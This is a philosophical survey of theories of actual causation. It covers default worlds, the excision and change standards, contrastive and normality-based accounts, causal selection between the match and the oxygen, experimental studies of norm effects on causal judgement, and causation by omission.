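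Now suppose that it takes two bullets to kill the victim, so that $D = \min(A_1, A_2)$. The default world gives the same verdict as before, but changing only the first shot now saves the victim, so the first shot is a cause by itself. Comparison with the default world alone doesn't show whether one bullet would have been enough, or which details are irrelevant. If the first assassin also sneezed, and nobody sneezes in the default world, then by the rule the shots and the sneeze caused the death. Halpern's definition has a condition that excludes the sneeze, but here we have to change the sneeze separately to see that it had no effect.

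In return, a single default world distinguishes two cases whose equations have the same form, the antidote in unpoisoned coffee and the match in the lightning fire. Halpern and Hitchcock needed their ordering to do this. In the default world for the coffee, there is no poison and no antidote, and the victim lives. The actual world differs only in the antidote, so the antidote caused nothing. In the default world for the forest, there is no lightning, no match and no fire, so the lightning and the match caused the fire.

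The method does less well with preemption. If Billy throws whenever Suzy doesn't, the window still breaks in a world that obeys the equations and lacks her throw, so the method doesn't count her throw as a cause. For a similar case, in which a second assassin will shoot if the first one fails, Miao uses one variable for whether the victim is dead early on and another for whether he is dead by a later time. The first assassin's shot then caused the early death but did not cause him to be dead by the later time. Schaffer's contrasts also made it possible to fall back on timing in this way.

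Some situations have no default world. Two chess players toss a coin to decide who moves first, and it lands heads, so Player 1 does. Neither heads nor tails is the normal result. Miao, who credits the difficulty to Blanchard and Schaffer, simply changes heads to tails and finds that Player 2 would have moved first, so the coin's landing heads caused Player 1 to move first. Had it landed tails, the same tweak in reverse would show that tails caused Player 2 to move first. (An ordering could also handle the coin, by ranking the two results as equally normal, but a single default world has no room for a tie.)

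The coin is easy to tweak because it has only two sides. Schaffer's train switch has three settings, and the procedure gives no way to choose between the other two. Changing local to broken adds the passengers' arrival at the station to the list of differences, but changing it to express does not, so the procedure doesn't resolve the original disagreement about the train.

### Removing the cause or altering it

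Choosing a tweak includes deciding whether to remove the cause or replace it with something similar. McDonnell's *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) calls Lewis's policy of removing the cause from history the excision standard. It contrasts this with a change standard, on which any alteration to an event, however small, means that the event does not occur.

Suppose Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it. If we excise the throw, the bottle stays whole. If we only change it, she might throw a heavy green ball instead, and the bottle breaks anyway. We can apply either standard to the cause and either to the effect, which gives four versions of the but-for test:

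| Cause | Effect | What the test requires | Does Suzy's throw pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| excise | excise | without the throw, nothing about the smash remains | no: the glass, for instance, keeps its colour |
| change | change | any change to the throw changes the smash | no: a green ball does the same |
| change | excise | any change to the throw leaves nothing of the smash | no, for both reasons |
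| excise | change | without the throw, something about the smash is different | yes |

Only the last version gives the right answer, so McDonnell recommends a double standard: excise the cause, then see whether the effect changes.

As it stands, this test lets in far too much. Every object exerts some gravity, so removing almost any earlier event would alter the smash in some tiny way. Removing every feature of a throw would also leave a void, which would disturb everything around it. McDonnell therefore counts only an event's essential features, meaning the ones that characterise it in the context. Let $P(c)$ mean that at least one essential feature of $c$ is present, and let $O(e)$ mean that all the essential features of $e$ are. Then $e$ depends on $c$ if

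$$\neg P(c) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg O(e).$$

In words, if $c$ had not occurred even in part, $e$ would not have occurred in full.

The double standard implies that causation is sometimes not transitive. Suppose someone throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame sets fire to the curtains. The salts caused the purple flame, because without them the flame would not have been purple. The purple flame caused the curtains to catch fire, because without any flame they would not have. But the salts did not cause the curtains to catch fire. Schaffer can describe the same failure as a shift of contrast, since the first claim compares the purple flame with an ordinary one and the second compares it with no flame.

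The weak point is the notion of an essential feature. In one of McDonnell's illustrations, the essential features of the event are Suzy, the ball and the throw, so excising the event means removing all three. But most people who wonder what would have happened without the throw imagine Suzy still there, doing nothing. McDonnell leaves open how a context selects the essential features, so we still don't know how it selects the contrast.

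The change standard is also sometimes useful. Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at anything red, pecks at a scarlet patch. According to McDonnell, Christian List and Peter Menzies hold that the patch's being scarlet did not cause the peck, because if it had not been scarlet it would have been some other red. McDonnell replies that such a strict rule would exclude too many ordinary causal claims. For example, Socrates's drinking hemlock would not have caused his death if many other poisons would also have killed him. For a contrastivist, the patch's being scarlet rather than green caused the peck, but its being scarlet rather than crimson did not.

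McDonnell argues that Schaffer and the users of structural models face the same difficulty as Lewis. If the only drinks in a model are hemlock and arsenic, for instance, Socrates's choice of hemlock does not count as a cause of his death.

### Does nature supply the defaults?

If the world itself determined what is normal, nobody would have to choose it. Maudlin's *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* gives the best reason to hope that the world does. It describes a world that obeys Newton's laws, in which forces act only between particles less than an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only particle Q has come that close to it in the meantime. We conclude that the collision with Q set P moving. If we add any number of machines, each ready to fire an identical particle at P if Q strays from its path, we no longer know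 what P would have done without Q, but we are just as sure that Q moved it.

Maudlin explains this by the form of the laws. Newton's first law says how a body behaves when nothing acts on it, and the second says how forces make it deviate from that behaviour. Maudlin calls laws of this form "quasi-Newtonian". Where they hold, the primary effects are deviations, and the causes are whatever produced them. He takes the example to show that causation isn't a matter of counterfactuals at all, but we can also use his explanation to choose a contrast world. P stays at rest by default, so we compare the actual world with one in which nothing touches P. The machines don't fire in that world either, so they make no difference.

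People think about many other things in this way. Coroners look for the cause of a death, but nobody records the causes of a person surviving an ordinary day. A gun doesn't fire unless something acts on it, and the imaginary neurons in philosophers' diagrams stay inactive until another neuron stimulates them.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses defaults differently. A variable's default value is the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes, and it typically represents a state that sustains itself. Any other value is deviant. Hitchcock calls the network of variables connecting a cause to an effect self-contained if every variable in it has its default value whenever all its direct influences have theirs. He holds that people's judgements about causes in such networks tend strongly to agree with the but-for test.

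Suppose an assassin poisons someone's coffee, and a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin had not. The backup's variable violates the principle because it takes its deviant value, poisoning, when the assassin does nothing. So the network isn't self-contained, and we shouldn't expect the but-for test to work. Here we use the defaults to judge when the plain comparison with "the assassin does nothing" is reliable, not to choose a contrast world.

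Most of the case against natural defaults comes from the same two authors. Hitchcock notes that everyday biology treats being alive as the default, but death may look like the default to a physiologist, because staying alive takes constant effort. The choice affects his own theory. If death is the default in the simplest poisoning, with no backup, then an assassin who does nothing (default) leaves the victim alive (deviant), which breaks the principle. The case is then no longer self-contained, though nothing about the murder has changed. The default can also depend on a case's history. In the story of Lazarus, whom Jesus raised from the dead, the default is that he stays dead, because he began the day dead.

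Maudlin points out that some laws provide no defaults. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is occupied or empty, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. An occupied square has no natural tendency to stay occupied. The cause of its state is the whole three-by-three pattern around it a moment earlier, the cause of that pattern is the five-by-five pattern before it, and so on. Maudlin thinks it likely that the real laws of physics are also not quasi-Newtonian. If so, there may be little more to say at the level of physics than that an event's cause is everything in the past that could have influenced it.

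So the defaults that people use come from a higher level of description, where we divide the world into things like windows and guns, and we can divide it in more than one way. Maudlin returns to McDermott's fielder, who catches a ball that was heading for a window behind a thick wall. If we think of a window, the ball threatened it and the catch removed the threat. If we think of a "protected window", made up of the window and its wall, an ordinary ball was never a threat, and nothing had to prevent a hit. The facts about what would have happened are the same either way. Maudlin uses the case against counterfactual theories of causation, but it is an equally good objection to the idea that nature alone fixes the defaults.

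This doesn't make defaults arbitrary, because the generalisations behind them can be more or less reliable, as Maudlin stresses. If windows often shattered for no reason, it would be a mistake to treat being whole as a window's natural state. But two equally reliable ways of dividing up a scene can still give different defaults, as with the window and its wall. Blanchard and Schaffer complain that defaults are close to a free parameter, and in cases like this one the complaint seems right.

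### Rules that choose the contrast

Some institutions use a rule to choose the contrast. On Schaffer's account, courts compare the defendant's breach of duty with lawful conduct, and what happened to the plaintiff with a better outcome.

Weber and De Bal retell two of his cases. In one, a lifeguard naps on duty and a boy drowns. The napping caused the drowning if the contrast is paying attention, but presumably not if the contrast is going off to smoke a cigarette. The second comparison is no use to a court, because leaving to smoke would also have been a breach of duty. In the other case, Jones, who has no medical licence, operates on Smith, who dies. Jones's liability depends heavily on whether Smith would have died that day anyway or lived another forty years.

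A legal rule can require something other than the default, in the sense of what usually happens. Even if every lifeguard on that beach naps every afternoon, the court still compares the nap with keeping watch. More than one world can also satisfy the same rule. Jones could have obeyed the law by leaving Smith alone, in which case Smith might have died just as soon, or by sending him to a competent surgeon, who might have saved him. The court has to decide which of these the law required of Jones, and no fact about the operation will settle that. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, also defends a contrastive account, and argues that what counts as a cause "in fact" is partly a legal question.

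Medical trials have a rule of their own, because the plan of the trial names the treatment that the new one has to beat. Miao cites the standard measures of a treatment's effect as examples of contrast. One is the risk difference,

$$\Pr[Y^{a=1} = 1] - \Pr[Y^{a=0} = 1],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the patient has the bad outcome, $Y^{a=1}$ is the outcome under the treatment and $Y^{a=0}$ is the outcome under the alternative. The risk ratio divides the first probability by the second instead of subtracting.

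In a hypothetical trial with three groups of 1,000 patients, 100 patients die within a year on a placebo, 60 on an older drug and 50 on a new drug.

| New drug compared with | Risks | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| placebo | 0.05 and 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| older drug | 0.05 and 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.83 |

The new drug prevents about 50 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with a placebo, and about 10 compared with the older drug. Both figures are correct, and there is no figure for deaths prevented that doesn't depend on a comparison. A doctor whose patients already take the older drug needs the second figure.

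These claims are about treatments in general, not about actual causes. Most of the 950 people who survived on the new drug would also have survived on a placebo, and we can't tell from the trial which ones wouldn't have. The rule determines what we compare the drug with, but the comparison is between groups.

### Is there a fixed list of causes?

Miao regards contrast as a convenience. On this view, causation consists of functions from causes to effects, and picking out "the actual causes" of an event is a mental shortcut that breaks down in complicated systems. The argument uses a circuit with $n$ switches and one light, where some rule determines from the switches whether the light is on. There are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules and $2^n$ settings of the switches, so the number of cases is

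$$2^{2^n} \times 2^n = 2^{2^n + n}.$$

Five switches give $2^{37}$ cases, or about 137 billion. Someone who believes that each case has a definite set of actual causes must either provide an algorithm that finds them in every case or admit that the idea works only in simple cases. Philosophers can't work through the cases one at a time, and adding variables for the mechanism doesn't help, because the circuit has no intermediate parts to represent.

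A defender can accept the demand for an algorithm, since Halpern's definition already applies to any such circuit. With no intermediate variables to freeze, a cause is a minimal set of switches such that setting them differently would have changed the light. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives an algorithm that lists the actual causes of an event in any model without causal loops, and proves that it lists exactly those causes. The algorithm uses Halpern's 2015 definition because that version freezes variables only at their actual values, which makes its central condition quick to check.

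That answers the challenge as Miao states it, but not the worry behind it. Suppose two switches are on and the light is on. In one circuit the light needs both switches on, and in another it needs only that the switches match. In both circuits, each switch is a cause of the light's being on by Halpern's definition. But turning both switches off would put out the first light and leave the second on, so the list of causes omits information that the rule contains. Lists can also become very long. If 21 switches are all on and the light stays on as long as most of them are, then any 11 switches together are a cause, which makes 352,716 causes.

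We also have to choose a definition, because the 2005 and 2015 versions give different answers for the two assassins, as they do for the lightning and the match. People's intuitions about assassins can help us choose, but few people have intuitions about an arbitrary circuit with five switches. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) offers a reason that doesn't rely on such intuitions. It argues that freezing everything off a path is a natural way to ask what a cause does along that path, though it grants that freezing variables at their actual values looks ad hoc at first.

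Miao thinks scientists would lose nothing by giving up the idea of actual causes, since the full model answers every question about what would happen if something changed. On this view, the idea is useful almost only for blame, responsibility and law, and theories of those could use the full model too. Halpern and Hitchcock are closer to this view than they seem, because they also find the objective facts in the equations. They would add that a judge who has the full model still has to get from it to a decision about one defendant, and that a definition of actual cause is a way to do that openly. The definition need not be the same for every purpose. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), nobody has found a universal mathematical definition of actual causation, and some authors now argue for having several.

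## Background conditions: why the match is named and the oxygen is not

A judge who has the full model of a fire still has to decide what to call its cause, and the model treats the match and the oxygen alike. Let $M$ be 1 if somebody strikes a match, $O$ be 1 if there is oxygen in the room, and $F$ be 1 if there is a fire. Then

$$F = \min(M, O),$$

and all three are in fact 1. Take away either the match or the oxygen and there is no fire, so each is a cause by the but-for test and on Halpern's definition. But people say that the match caused the fire. They call the oxygen a background condition, which the fire needed but which did not cause it. Philosophers call the question of what separates the two the problem of causal selection.

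The problem extends beyond the phrase "the cause". Schaffer points out that people can select several causes at once, as when an engineer blames a car accident on both the potholes and the missing stop sign.

### Is the choice capricious?

John Stuart Mill thought that people have no good reason for calling one condition the cause and leaving out the others. Suppose Jones eats a certain dish and dies, and would have lived if she had not eaten it. Other people eat the same dish and survive, because they are stronger or see a doctor sooner. Mill held that a cause is always followed by its effect, and the dish alone is not always followed by death. Only the dish together with Jones's health, the rest of her meal and perhaps the state of the atmosphere meets that standard. So he called the whole collection the real cause, and complained of the "capricious manner" in which people pick out one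 member of it. Lewis also refused to give causes a special status over conditions, but he did so because he counted each condition as a cause by itself.

Broadbent (2007), in *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, objects that both views imply that people are systematically mistaken but don't explain why. If there is no general difference between causes and conditions, it is odd that people keep using the word "cause" to distinguish them, and odder that courts punish people on the basis of that distinction.

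The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took the opposite view in *Causation in the Law*. They called the contrast between causes and mere conditions "an inseparable feature of all causal thinking". They observed that people tend to select human interventions and abnormal events as causes, and that the selection depends on context in two ways. After an explosion at a petrol station, people blame the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen. But someone discussing the chemistry of the explosion, or how to prevent others, may well count the oxygen as a cause. Broadbent calls this dependence on the context of inquiry. Suppose instead that a similar explosion happens in a factory after air leaks into a process that normally runs in a vacuum. Almost anyone would blame the air, whatever they were discussing. This is dependence on the context of occurrence.

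Hart and Honoré described what people do, for lawyers to use, but didn't explain why people favor those two kinds of event. The philosopher J. L. Mackie offered an explanation in 1974. He held that every causal claim answers a question about what made the difference between the case where the effect happened and other cases, within some range, where it did not. He called the range a causal field. When investigators ask what caused a factory explosion, their field contains only cases in which the factory exists and the sea has not flooded the town. These facts can't be the cause, because they are the same in every case in the field.

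More than one candidate cause may remain after the field is set. If Smith drives straight ahead and Brown swerves into him without warning, Mackie thinks that both actions caused the collision, but that Brown's matters more for moral and legal purposes. So in his account the field removes some candidates, and people's interests then favor some of those that remain.

Mackie's causal field explains the context of inquiry well, since a chemist and a fire inspector ask different questions. Broadbent objects that it doesn't explain the context of occurrence. Mackie doesn't say why we ask one question about an explosion at a petrol station and another about an explosion in a factory.

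### The famine and the Venusians

A cause and a background condition can also switch roles while the facts stay the same. In Hart and Honoré's example, an Indian peasant says that the drought caused a famine. The World Food Authority says that the cause was the government's failure to build up reserves, and treats the drought as a condition. Presumably the peasant is comparing this year with other years, and the Authority is comparing India with other countries.

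The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Venusians who land on Earth and see a forest fire. One of them says the fire was caused by the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere. The forest rangers would blame the lightning. Yet the rangers and the Venusians could agree on every fact about the forest, the lightning and the air, and on what would have happened without any one of them.

The equation for the fire doesn't distinguish the rangers from the Venusians, so each account of causation has to explain the difference in some other way. The table applies four accounts to the match in an ordinary room, and then to a case from *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* in which someone keeps striking a match in a container without oxygen, and nothing happens until someone pumps oxygen in.

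| | Room: match | Room: oxygen | Container: match | Container: oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffer | a cause | no alternative in play | no alternative in play | a cause |
| Halpern and Hitchcock | a cause | not a cause | not a cause | a cause |
| Miao | a cause | the same in both worlds, so not mentioned | the same in both worlds, so not mentioned | a cause |
| Montminy and Russo | a cause | a cause, but not worth mentioning | a cause, but not worth mentioning | a cause |

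### No alternative in play

With all four places filled in, Schaffer's account gives two true claims about the fire in the room. Striking the match rather than not striking it caused a fire rather than no fire, and the presence rather than the absence of oxygen caused a fire rather than no fire. The rangers and the Venusians should accept both kinds of claim, but they differ over which comparisons are open in their conversations. The rangers take the oxygen for granted and in effect ask what ignited it, while the Venusians take lightning for granted and ask what it ignited. Schaffer therefore accepts Mill's word "capricious" for how contrasts vary between conversations, but holds that once the contrasts are fixed, what people will call the cause is predictable. He regards this as essentially Mackie's view, and as the only plausible account of selection anyone has offered.

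The rangers also deny that oxygen caused the fire, and they seem to be right. This is a problem for Schaffer's account. If the rangers are considering no alternative to oxygen, then "the oxygen caused the fire" lacks a contrast and expresses no complete claim, so its denial should express no complete claim either. Schaffer concedes this in a note. He would like the sentence to express some false comparison when the rangers use it, but he doesn't suggest one.

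Perhaps the only alternatives that rangers regard as possible are small variations in the amount of oxygen in the air. The trees would have burned with very slightly less oxygen, so the usual amount, rather than very slightly less, did not cause a fire rather than no fire. The denial that oxygen caused the fire would then be true. But it is hard to believe that rangers have such variations in mind at all, and if they don't, the comparison comes from the theorist and not from their conversation.

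Schaffer also notes that selection seems to operate mainly on causes, with no clear counterpart for effects, and that it may eventually need its own treatment. This is a large concession, because he presents selection as one of several kinds of context-sensitivity that contrasts explain together.

### A less normal witness

Halpern and Hitchcock can make the denial true. Write each world as a list of the values of $M$, $O$ and $F$. They rank the three relevant worlds like this:

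$$(0, 1, 0) \succ (1, 1, 1) \succ (1, 0, 0).$$

The middle world is the actual one. In the first, which is the witness for the match, nobody strikes it and the air is as usual. In the last, which is the witness for the oxygen, somebody strikes a match in a room with no oxygen. This last world is less normal than the actual one, so the oxygen fails their extra clause and is not a cause. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the presence of oxygen is unusual, so its witness is no longer less normal than the actual world and the oxygen counts as a cause.

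Jonathan Livengood suggested to them that the match might still be the primary cause in the chamber, because the match changes and the oxygen is just there. The legal philosopher Michael Moore goes further and holds that only changes are events and only events are causes, so that the oxygen in the air could never be one. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that their framework can represent this view too. The modeler treats the state of the room at the start as normal, and any change as a departure from it. (On that rule, oxygen leaking into the chamber is a change, so it could still be a cause.)

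This account handles the context of occurrence, where Mackie's was weakest, but does worse with the context of inquiry. Suppose a chemistry teacher lights a match in a classroom and asks the pupils what caused it to burn, hoping to hear about oxygen. Oxygen is as normal in the classroom as in the forest, so the normality ordering should be the same and the pupil who says "oxygen" should be wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock allow context to affect what counts as normal, so they could say that the lesson calls for a different ordering. But the teacher doesn't think that rooms without oxygen are normal and is only asking the class to think about one, which sounds more like choosing a contrast than ranking worlds.

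### Leaving out what stays the same

Miao's procedure compares the actual world with a single default world. In the room, the default world has oxygen but no lit match and no fire. The match and the fire differ between the two worlds, so the match caused the fire. The oxygen goes unmentioned because it is the same in both. In the container, the default world has someone striking a match without oxygen, so the oxygen differs instead. Miao reasons the same way about a criminal, who could not have committed the crime without being born. Nobody calls the birth a cause, because the default world contains it too.

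This is an appealing account of communication, because a speaker and a listener who share a picture of the normal world need to exchange only the differences. But whoever puts the oxygen into the default world has already decided that it will not be a cause. We could just as well start from the actual fire and change the oxygen instead of the match, and we would then name the oxygen. And if people leave the oxygen out only to save words, they have no reason to deny that it caused the fire when somebody mentions it.

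### A cause that nobody mentions

Invariantists face that problem most directly. For Montminy and Russo, removing an event always counts as a relevant alteration, and without oxygen there would have been no fire. So if the presence of oxygen is an event, it caused the fire, whether rangers or Venusians are talking, and the rangers simply have no reason to say so.

They reply that when the rangers deny that the oxygen was a cause, the rangers mean only that it was not *the* cause. That is plausible for people who have just heard a philosopher's argument. But the engineer in the example of the potholes and the stop sign was not looking for a single cause, and would still leave out the oxygen in the car's engine.

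### Reversing the test

Broadbent also argues that contrastivism predicts which factor people will select once a contrast is chosen, but not which contrast they will choose. However much we know about a match, a room and the person holding the match, the theory doesn't predict whether that person will blame the match or the oxygen. Peter Lipton had answered a similar complaint about explanation by saying that his job was to explain how a contrast determines a good answer, not why people are interested in that contrast.

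Broadbent accepts the reply for explanation, where people may ask what they like, but not for law and morals. Suppose an arsonist burns down a warehouse. If we compare the burning warehouse with an empty plot, the builder who put up the warehouse made the difference. But courts send the arsonist to prison, not the builder, so the comparison they use can't be a matter of taste.

Broadbent therefore looks for something in the situation that settles the contrast, and proposes the closest world in which the *effect* does not happen. Lewis had started from the thought that without the cause there would have been no effect. Broadbent turns this round:

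$$\text{if } c \text{ causes } e, \text{ then } \neg O(e) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg O(c).$$

The test is whether the cause would also have been absent if the effect had not occurred. Suppose you strike a match in a warm, dry room and it lights. If it had not lit, that would have been because you had not struck it, and there would still have been oxygen in the room. So the striking passes the test, but the oxygen does not. If the warehouse had not burned, the arsonist would not have set fire to it, but the builder would still have built it. In the container into which someone pumped oxygen, the oxygen passes, because if there had been no flame, nobody would have pumped it in. The result therefore depends on the context of occurrence, as Broadbent wanted.

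Broadbent's test asks whether the match would have gone unstruck if there had been no flame. Passing it is only a necessary condition for causation, since Broadbent thinks no statement about what would have happened can be sufficient. The test also requires reasoning backwards from the effect, which Lewis's standard way of judging closeness excludes. For Lewis, the closest world without a flame is one where you strike the match and a small miracle stops it from lighting, so the match would fail the test. Broadbent therefore spends two chapters defending backward reasoning.

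Even if such reasoning is legitimate, it can give the wrong answer. For example, a third of the matches in the box might be duds. If this match had not lit, the most likely reason would be that it was a dud, and you would still have struck it. The striking therefore fails the test, although it is as clearly a cause as before.

Sometimes the test gives no clear answer. In Broadbent's example, a pool player misses a shot. An opponent blames drink and the player blames a slope in the table, and each can truly say that without that factor the shot would have gone in. But it is unclear whether, if the player had not missed, the player would have been sober, the table flat, or the shot lucky. Lipton found such backward counterfactuals vague. The Venusian example is also a problem for the test. If the forest had not burned, there would still have been oxygen, so for the Venusian to be right to name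 oxygen as the cause, Venusians would have to judge differently which fireless world is closest.

### Professors, assistants and pens

Several of these proposals rely on what people regard as normal, and psychologists and philosophers have tested whether this affects what people call a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock retell the best-known story, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them despite her reminders. One Monday Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

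Each participant read either "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem" and rated it from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The sentence about Smith averaged 2.2, and the one about the assistant averaged below zero. Nobody had to choose between the two, so the question format didn't force the gap.

Justin Sytsma, Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7. They also wrote a version in which professors may take the pens too:

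| | Professor Smith caused the problem | The assistant caused the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only assistants may take pens | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Both may take pens | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The effect was smaller this time. The original 2.2 corresponds to 6.2 on the new scale, while 4.05 is almost exactly neutral. In the version where Smith broke no rule, Smith's rating was about one point lower and the assistant's was about one point higher, although the assistant did the same thing in both versions. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that people judge causes partly by comparing them with one another.

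The normality ordering explains both parts of this result. The problem arises only if both take a pen, so the equation has the same form as the one for the match and the oxygen. The witness for Smith as a cause is a world where only the assistant takes a pen, which breaks no rule, while the witness for the assistant is a world where only Smith takes one, which still breaks the rule and so is less normal. If professors may take pens, the two witnesses are about equally normal, so the ratings should be close.

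Blame would be a simpler explanation, and it probably plays some part in the story about Smith. People may say "caused" when they mean "is to blame for", and the psychologist Mark Alicke found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they think badly of that person. But blame can't easily explain why Hitchcock and Knobe found the same effect with norms of proper functioning, the kind a faulty machine violates, because people don't usually think that a machine has done something wrong.

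Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, including Knobe, studied the assistant's side of the effect in 2015. They called it causal superseding, meaning that one person's violation of a norm makes another person seem less of a cause. It also occurred without any wrongdoing. In one story, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins only if the coin lands heads *and* the total is high enough. Alex gets heads and a 12. People gave the coin more credit when any total above 2 was enough than when Alex needed more than 11. In the second case, the coin got less credit because the winning roll was unlikely.

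Superseding depends on how the causes combine. Kominsky and colleagues found it when the outcome needed both factors, but not when either was enough. In a story from a 2017 paper by Thomas Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, a boss tells Suzy to come in at nine and tells Billy to stay away, but both arrive and set off a motion detector. They found that Billy's disobedience makes him seem more of a cause if the detector needs two people, but less of a cause if one is enough. They called the second effect abnormal deflation.

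### Sampling the alternatives

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe explain all these effects by supposing that people imagine different versions of what happened, and imagine normal versions more often. Let $p$ be the chance that an imagined version contains the cause $C$. If the version lacks $C$, the person keeps everything else as it actually was and checks whether the effect disappears. If the version contains $C$, the person lets the other factors vary, again according to how normal they are, and checks whether the effect occurs. The strength of the cause is the share of these checks that it passes:

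$$\kappa(C) = (1 - p)\,N + p\,S.$$

$N$ is 1 if the effect would not have occurred without $C$, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the chance that the effect occurs when $C$ occurs and the other factors vary.

Suppose there is one other factor, which occurs in an imagined version with chance $q$. If the effect needs both, then $N = 1$ and $S = q$. If either is enough, the other factor would have produced the effect anyway, so $N = 0$, and $C$ by itself is sufficient, so $S = 1$. Therefore

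$$\kappa_{\text{both needed}}(C) = 1 - p(1 - q), \qquad \kappa_{\text{either enough}}(C) = p.$$

When the effect needs both factors, a factor is a stronger cause the rarer it is, and a weaker cause the rarer the other factor is. This weakening is called supersession. When either factor is enough to produce the effect, a factor is a weaker cause the rarer it is, and the rarity of the other factor makes no difference.

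Suppose that people imagine a lit match in one out of ten versions of the situation and oxygen in 99 out of 100. The match then has a causal strength of about 1.00 and the oxygen about 0.11. On this measure, a background condition is a cause, but a very weak one.

Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas proposed a different measure in 2023. They assume that people imagine versions that are both likely in advance and similar to what actually happened, and that they call $C$ a cause of $E$ to the degree that the two are correlated across those versions. If we leave out the pull towards what actually happened, the correlations for two independent factors are

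$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}} \ \text{ if both are needed}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{p+q-pq}} \ \text{ if either is enough}.$$

Here are the results of both formulas for Alex's game, where the coin has a chance of 1/2 and the roll has a chance of 35/36 or 1/36:

| | Icard and colleagues: coin | Icard and colleagues: roll | Correlation: coin | Correlation: roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex needs more than 2 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
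| Alex needs more than 11 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

Both measures therefore predict that the coin is judged less of a cause when the roll is unlikely, and both predict abnormal deflation. They disagree about the partner's causal strength when either factor is enough on its own. On the first measure, Billy's causal strength doesn't depend on whether anyone expected Suzy. On the second, Billy is a weaker cause the more expected Suzy was, because the detector would then usually have gone off without him. Quillien and Lucas reanalyzed earlier data and ran new experiments, and report that the correlation measure fits people's judgements better than its rivals.

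Tania Lombrozo has suggested that people may judge this way because they want to find causes that will work in other situations too. Striking a match starts a fire in nearly any dry room on Earth, while adding oxygen starts one only where something is already hot enough to burn but has no oxygen.

The normality ordering predicts some of this pattern. When the effect needs both factors, the witness for the coin is a world with tails and the same roll. If Alex needed a 12, that world still contains a 12, which makes it less normal, so the ordering predicts superseding. But it gives only a ranking, not a number that we could compare with an average rating.

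When either factor is enough, the ordering gives the wrong results. The only witness for either arrival is a world in which neither Suzy nor Billy arrives. Halpern and Hitchcock grade a cause by its best witness, so Suzy and Billy must be equally good causes, whatever the boss told them. Their rule of thumb gives an even worse result. In the witness world Billy does as he was told and Suzy doesn't, so that world is incomparable with the actual one, and neither arrival is a cause. But people do think that someone set off the detector, and they favor Suzy as the cause.

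The failure comes from looking only at worlds where the cause is absent. In the sampling model, Suzy's credit comes from the versions in which she arrives, because the detector goes off in all of them. Schaffer's rough condition has the same limitation, since it concerns only what would have happened if an alternative had replaced the cause. A contrastivist could answer that the condition determines whether something is a cause, not how strong a cause it is. But if each person's arrival is contrasted with their absence, the condition implies that neither arrival set off the detector, so Suzy's higher rating has to come from something other than that comparison.

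## Omissions: the gardener and the Queen

People seldom say that oxygen caused a fire, although it was there and the fire needed it, but they readily name some absences as causes. Suppose a gardener whose job is to water the flowers doesn't water them for a month, and they die. Nearly everyone will say that the gardener's failure to water the flowers caused them to die. Philosophers call this causation by omission, and they usually treat failures to act together with other absences, such as a lack of rain.

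Causation by omission raises two puzzles. First, something that never happened seems unable to cause anything. Second, if the flowers died because the gardener didn't water them, it is hard to see why they didn't also die because the Queen of England didn't water them, since they would have lived if she had.

### How can something that did not happen be a cause?

Most philosophers think that causes are events, but not watering the flowers doesn't look like an event, and no energy passes from it to the flowers. Lewis agrees that absences are not events. In *Causation as Influence* he calls them "bogus entities", since a fridge without beer doesn't contain an extra thing called an absence of beer. But he holds that absences can be causes, as when a lack of food causes hunger. The hunger can depend on whether there was food, even if no such thing as the absence of food exists. He accepts that,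 strictly speaking, nothing at all is then the cause, and that causation in such cases isn't a relation.

Helen Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), denies that absences are causes. For her, the causal history of a fire is a network of events. Jones's failure to close the fire doors isn't an event, so it did not cause the fire. It can still help explain the fire, and she thinks ordinary speakers fail to distinguish "because" from "caused". Phil Dowe takes a similar view but calls such cases "quasi-causation". An omission quasi-causes an outcome if some process caused the outcome and the missing action would have prevented it by interfering with that process. If a father doesn't grab his child and a car hits her, his failure quasi-caused the accident, provided grabbing her would have prevented it.

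One difficulty for both is that much ordinary causation runs through absences. Beheading kills by cutting off the blood supply, so the prisoner dies from a lack of oxygenated blood in the brain. In many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring drives the hammer forward because the catch no longer blocks it. A theory that bans absences and requires an unbroken chain of events from cause to effect must deny that the blow caused the death or that pulling the trigger fired the gun. Schaffer has argued since 2000 that such a theory is too restrictive. Dowe uses the same fact to explain how people talk. If absences are so common in the middle of causal chains, people often can't tell causation from quasi-causation and therefore have little reason to insist on the distinction.

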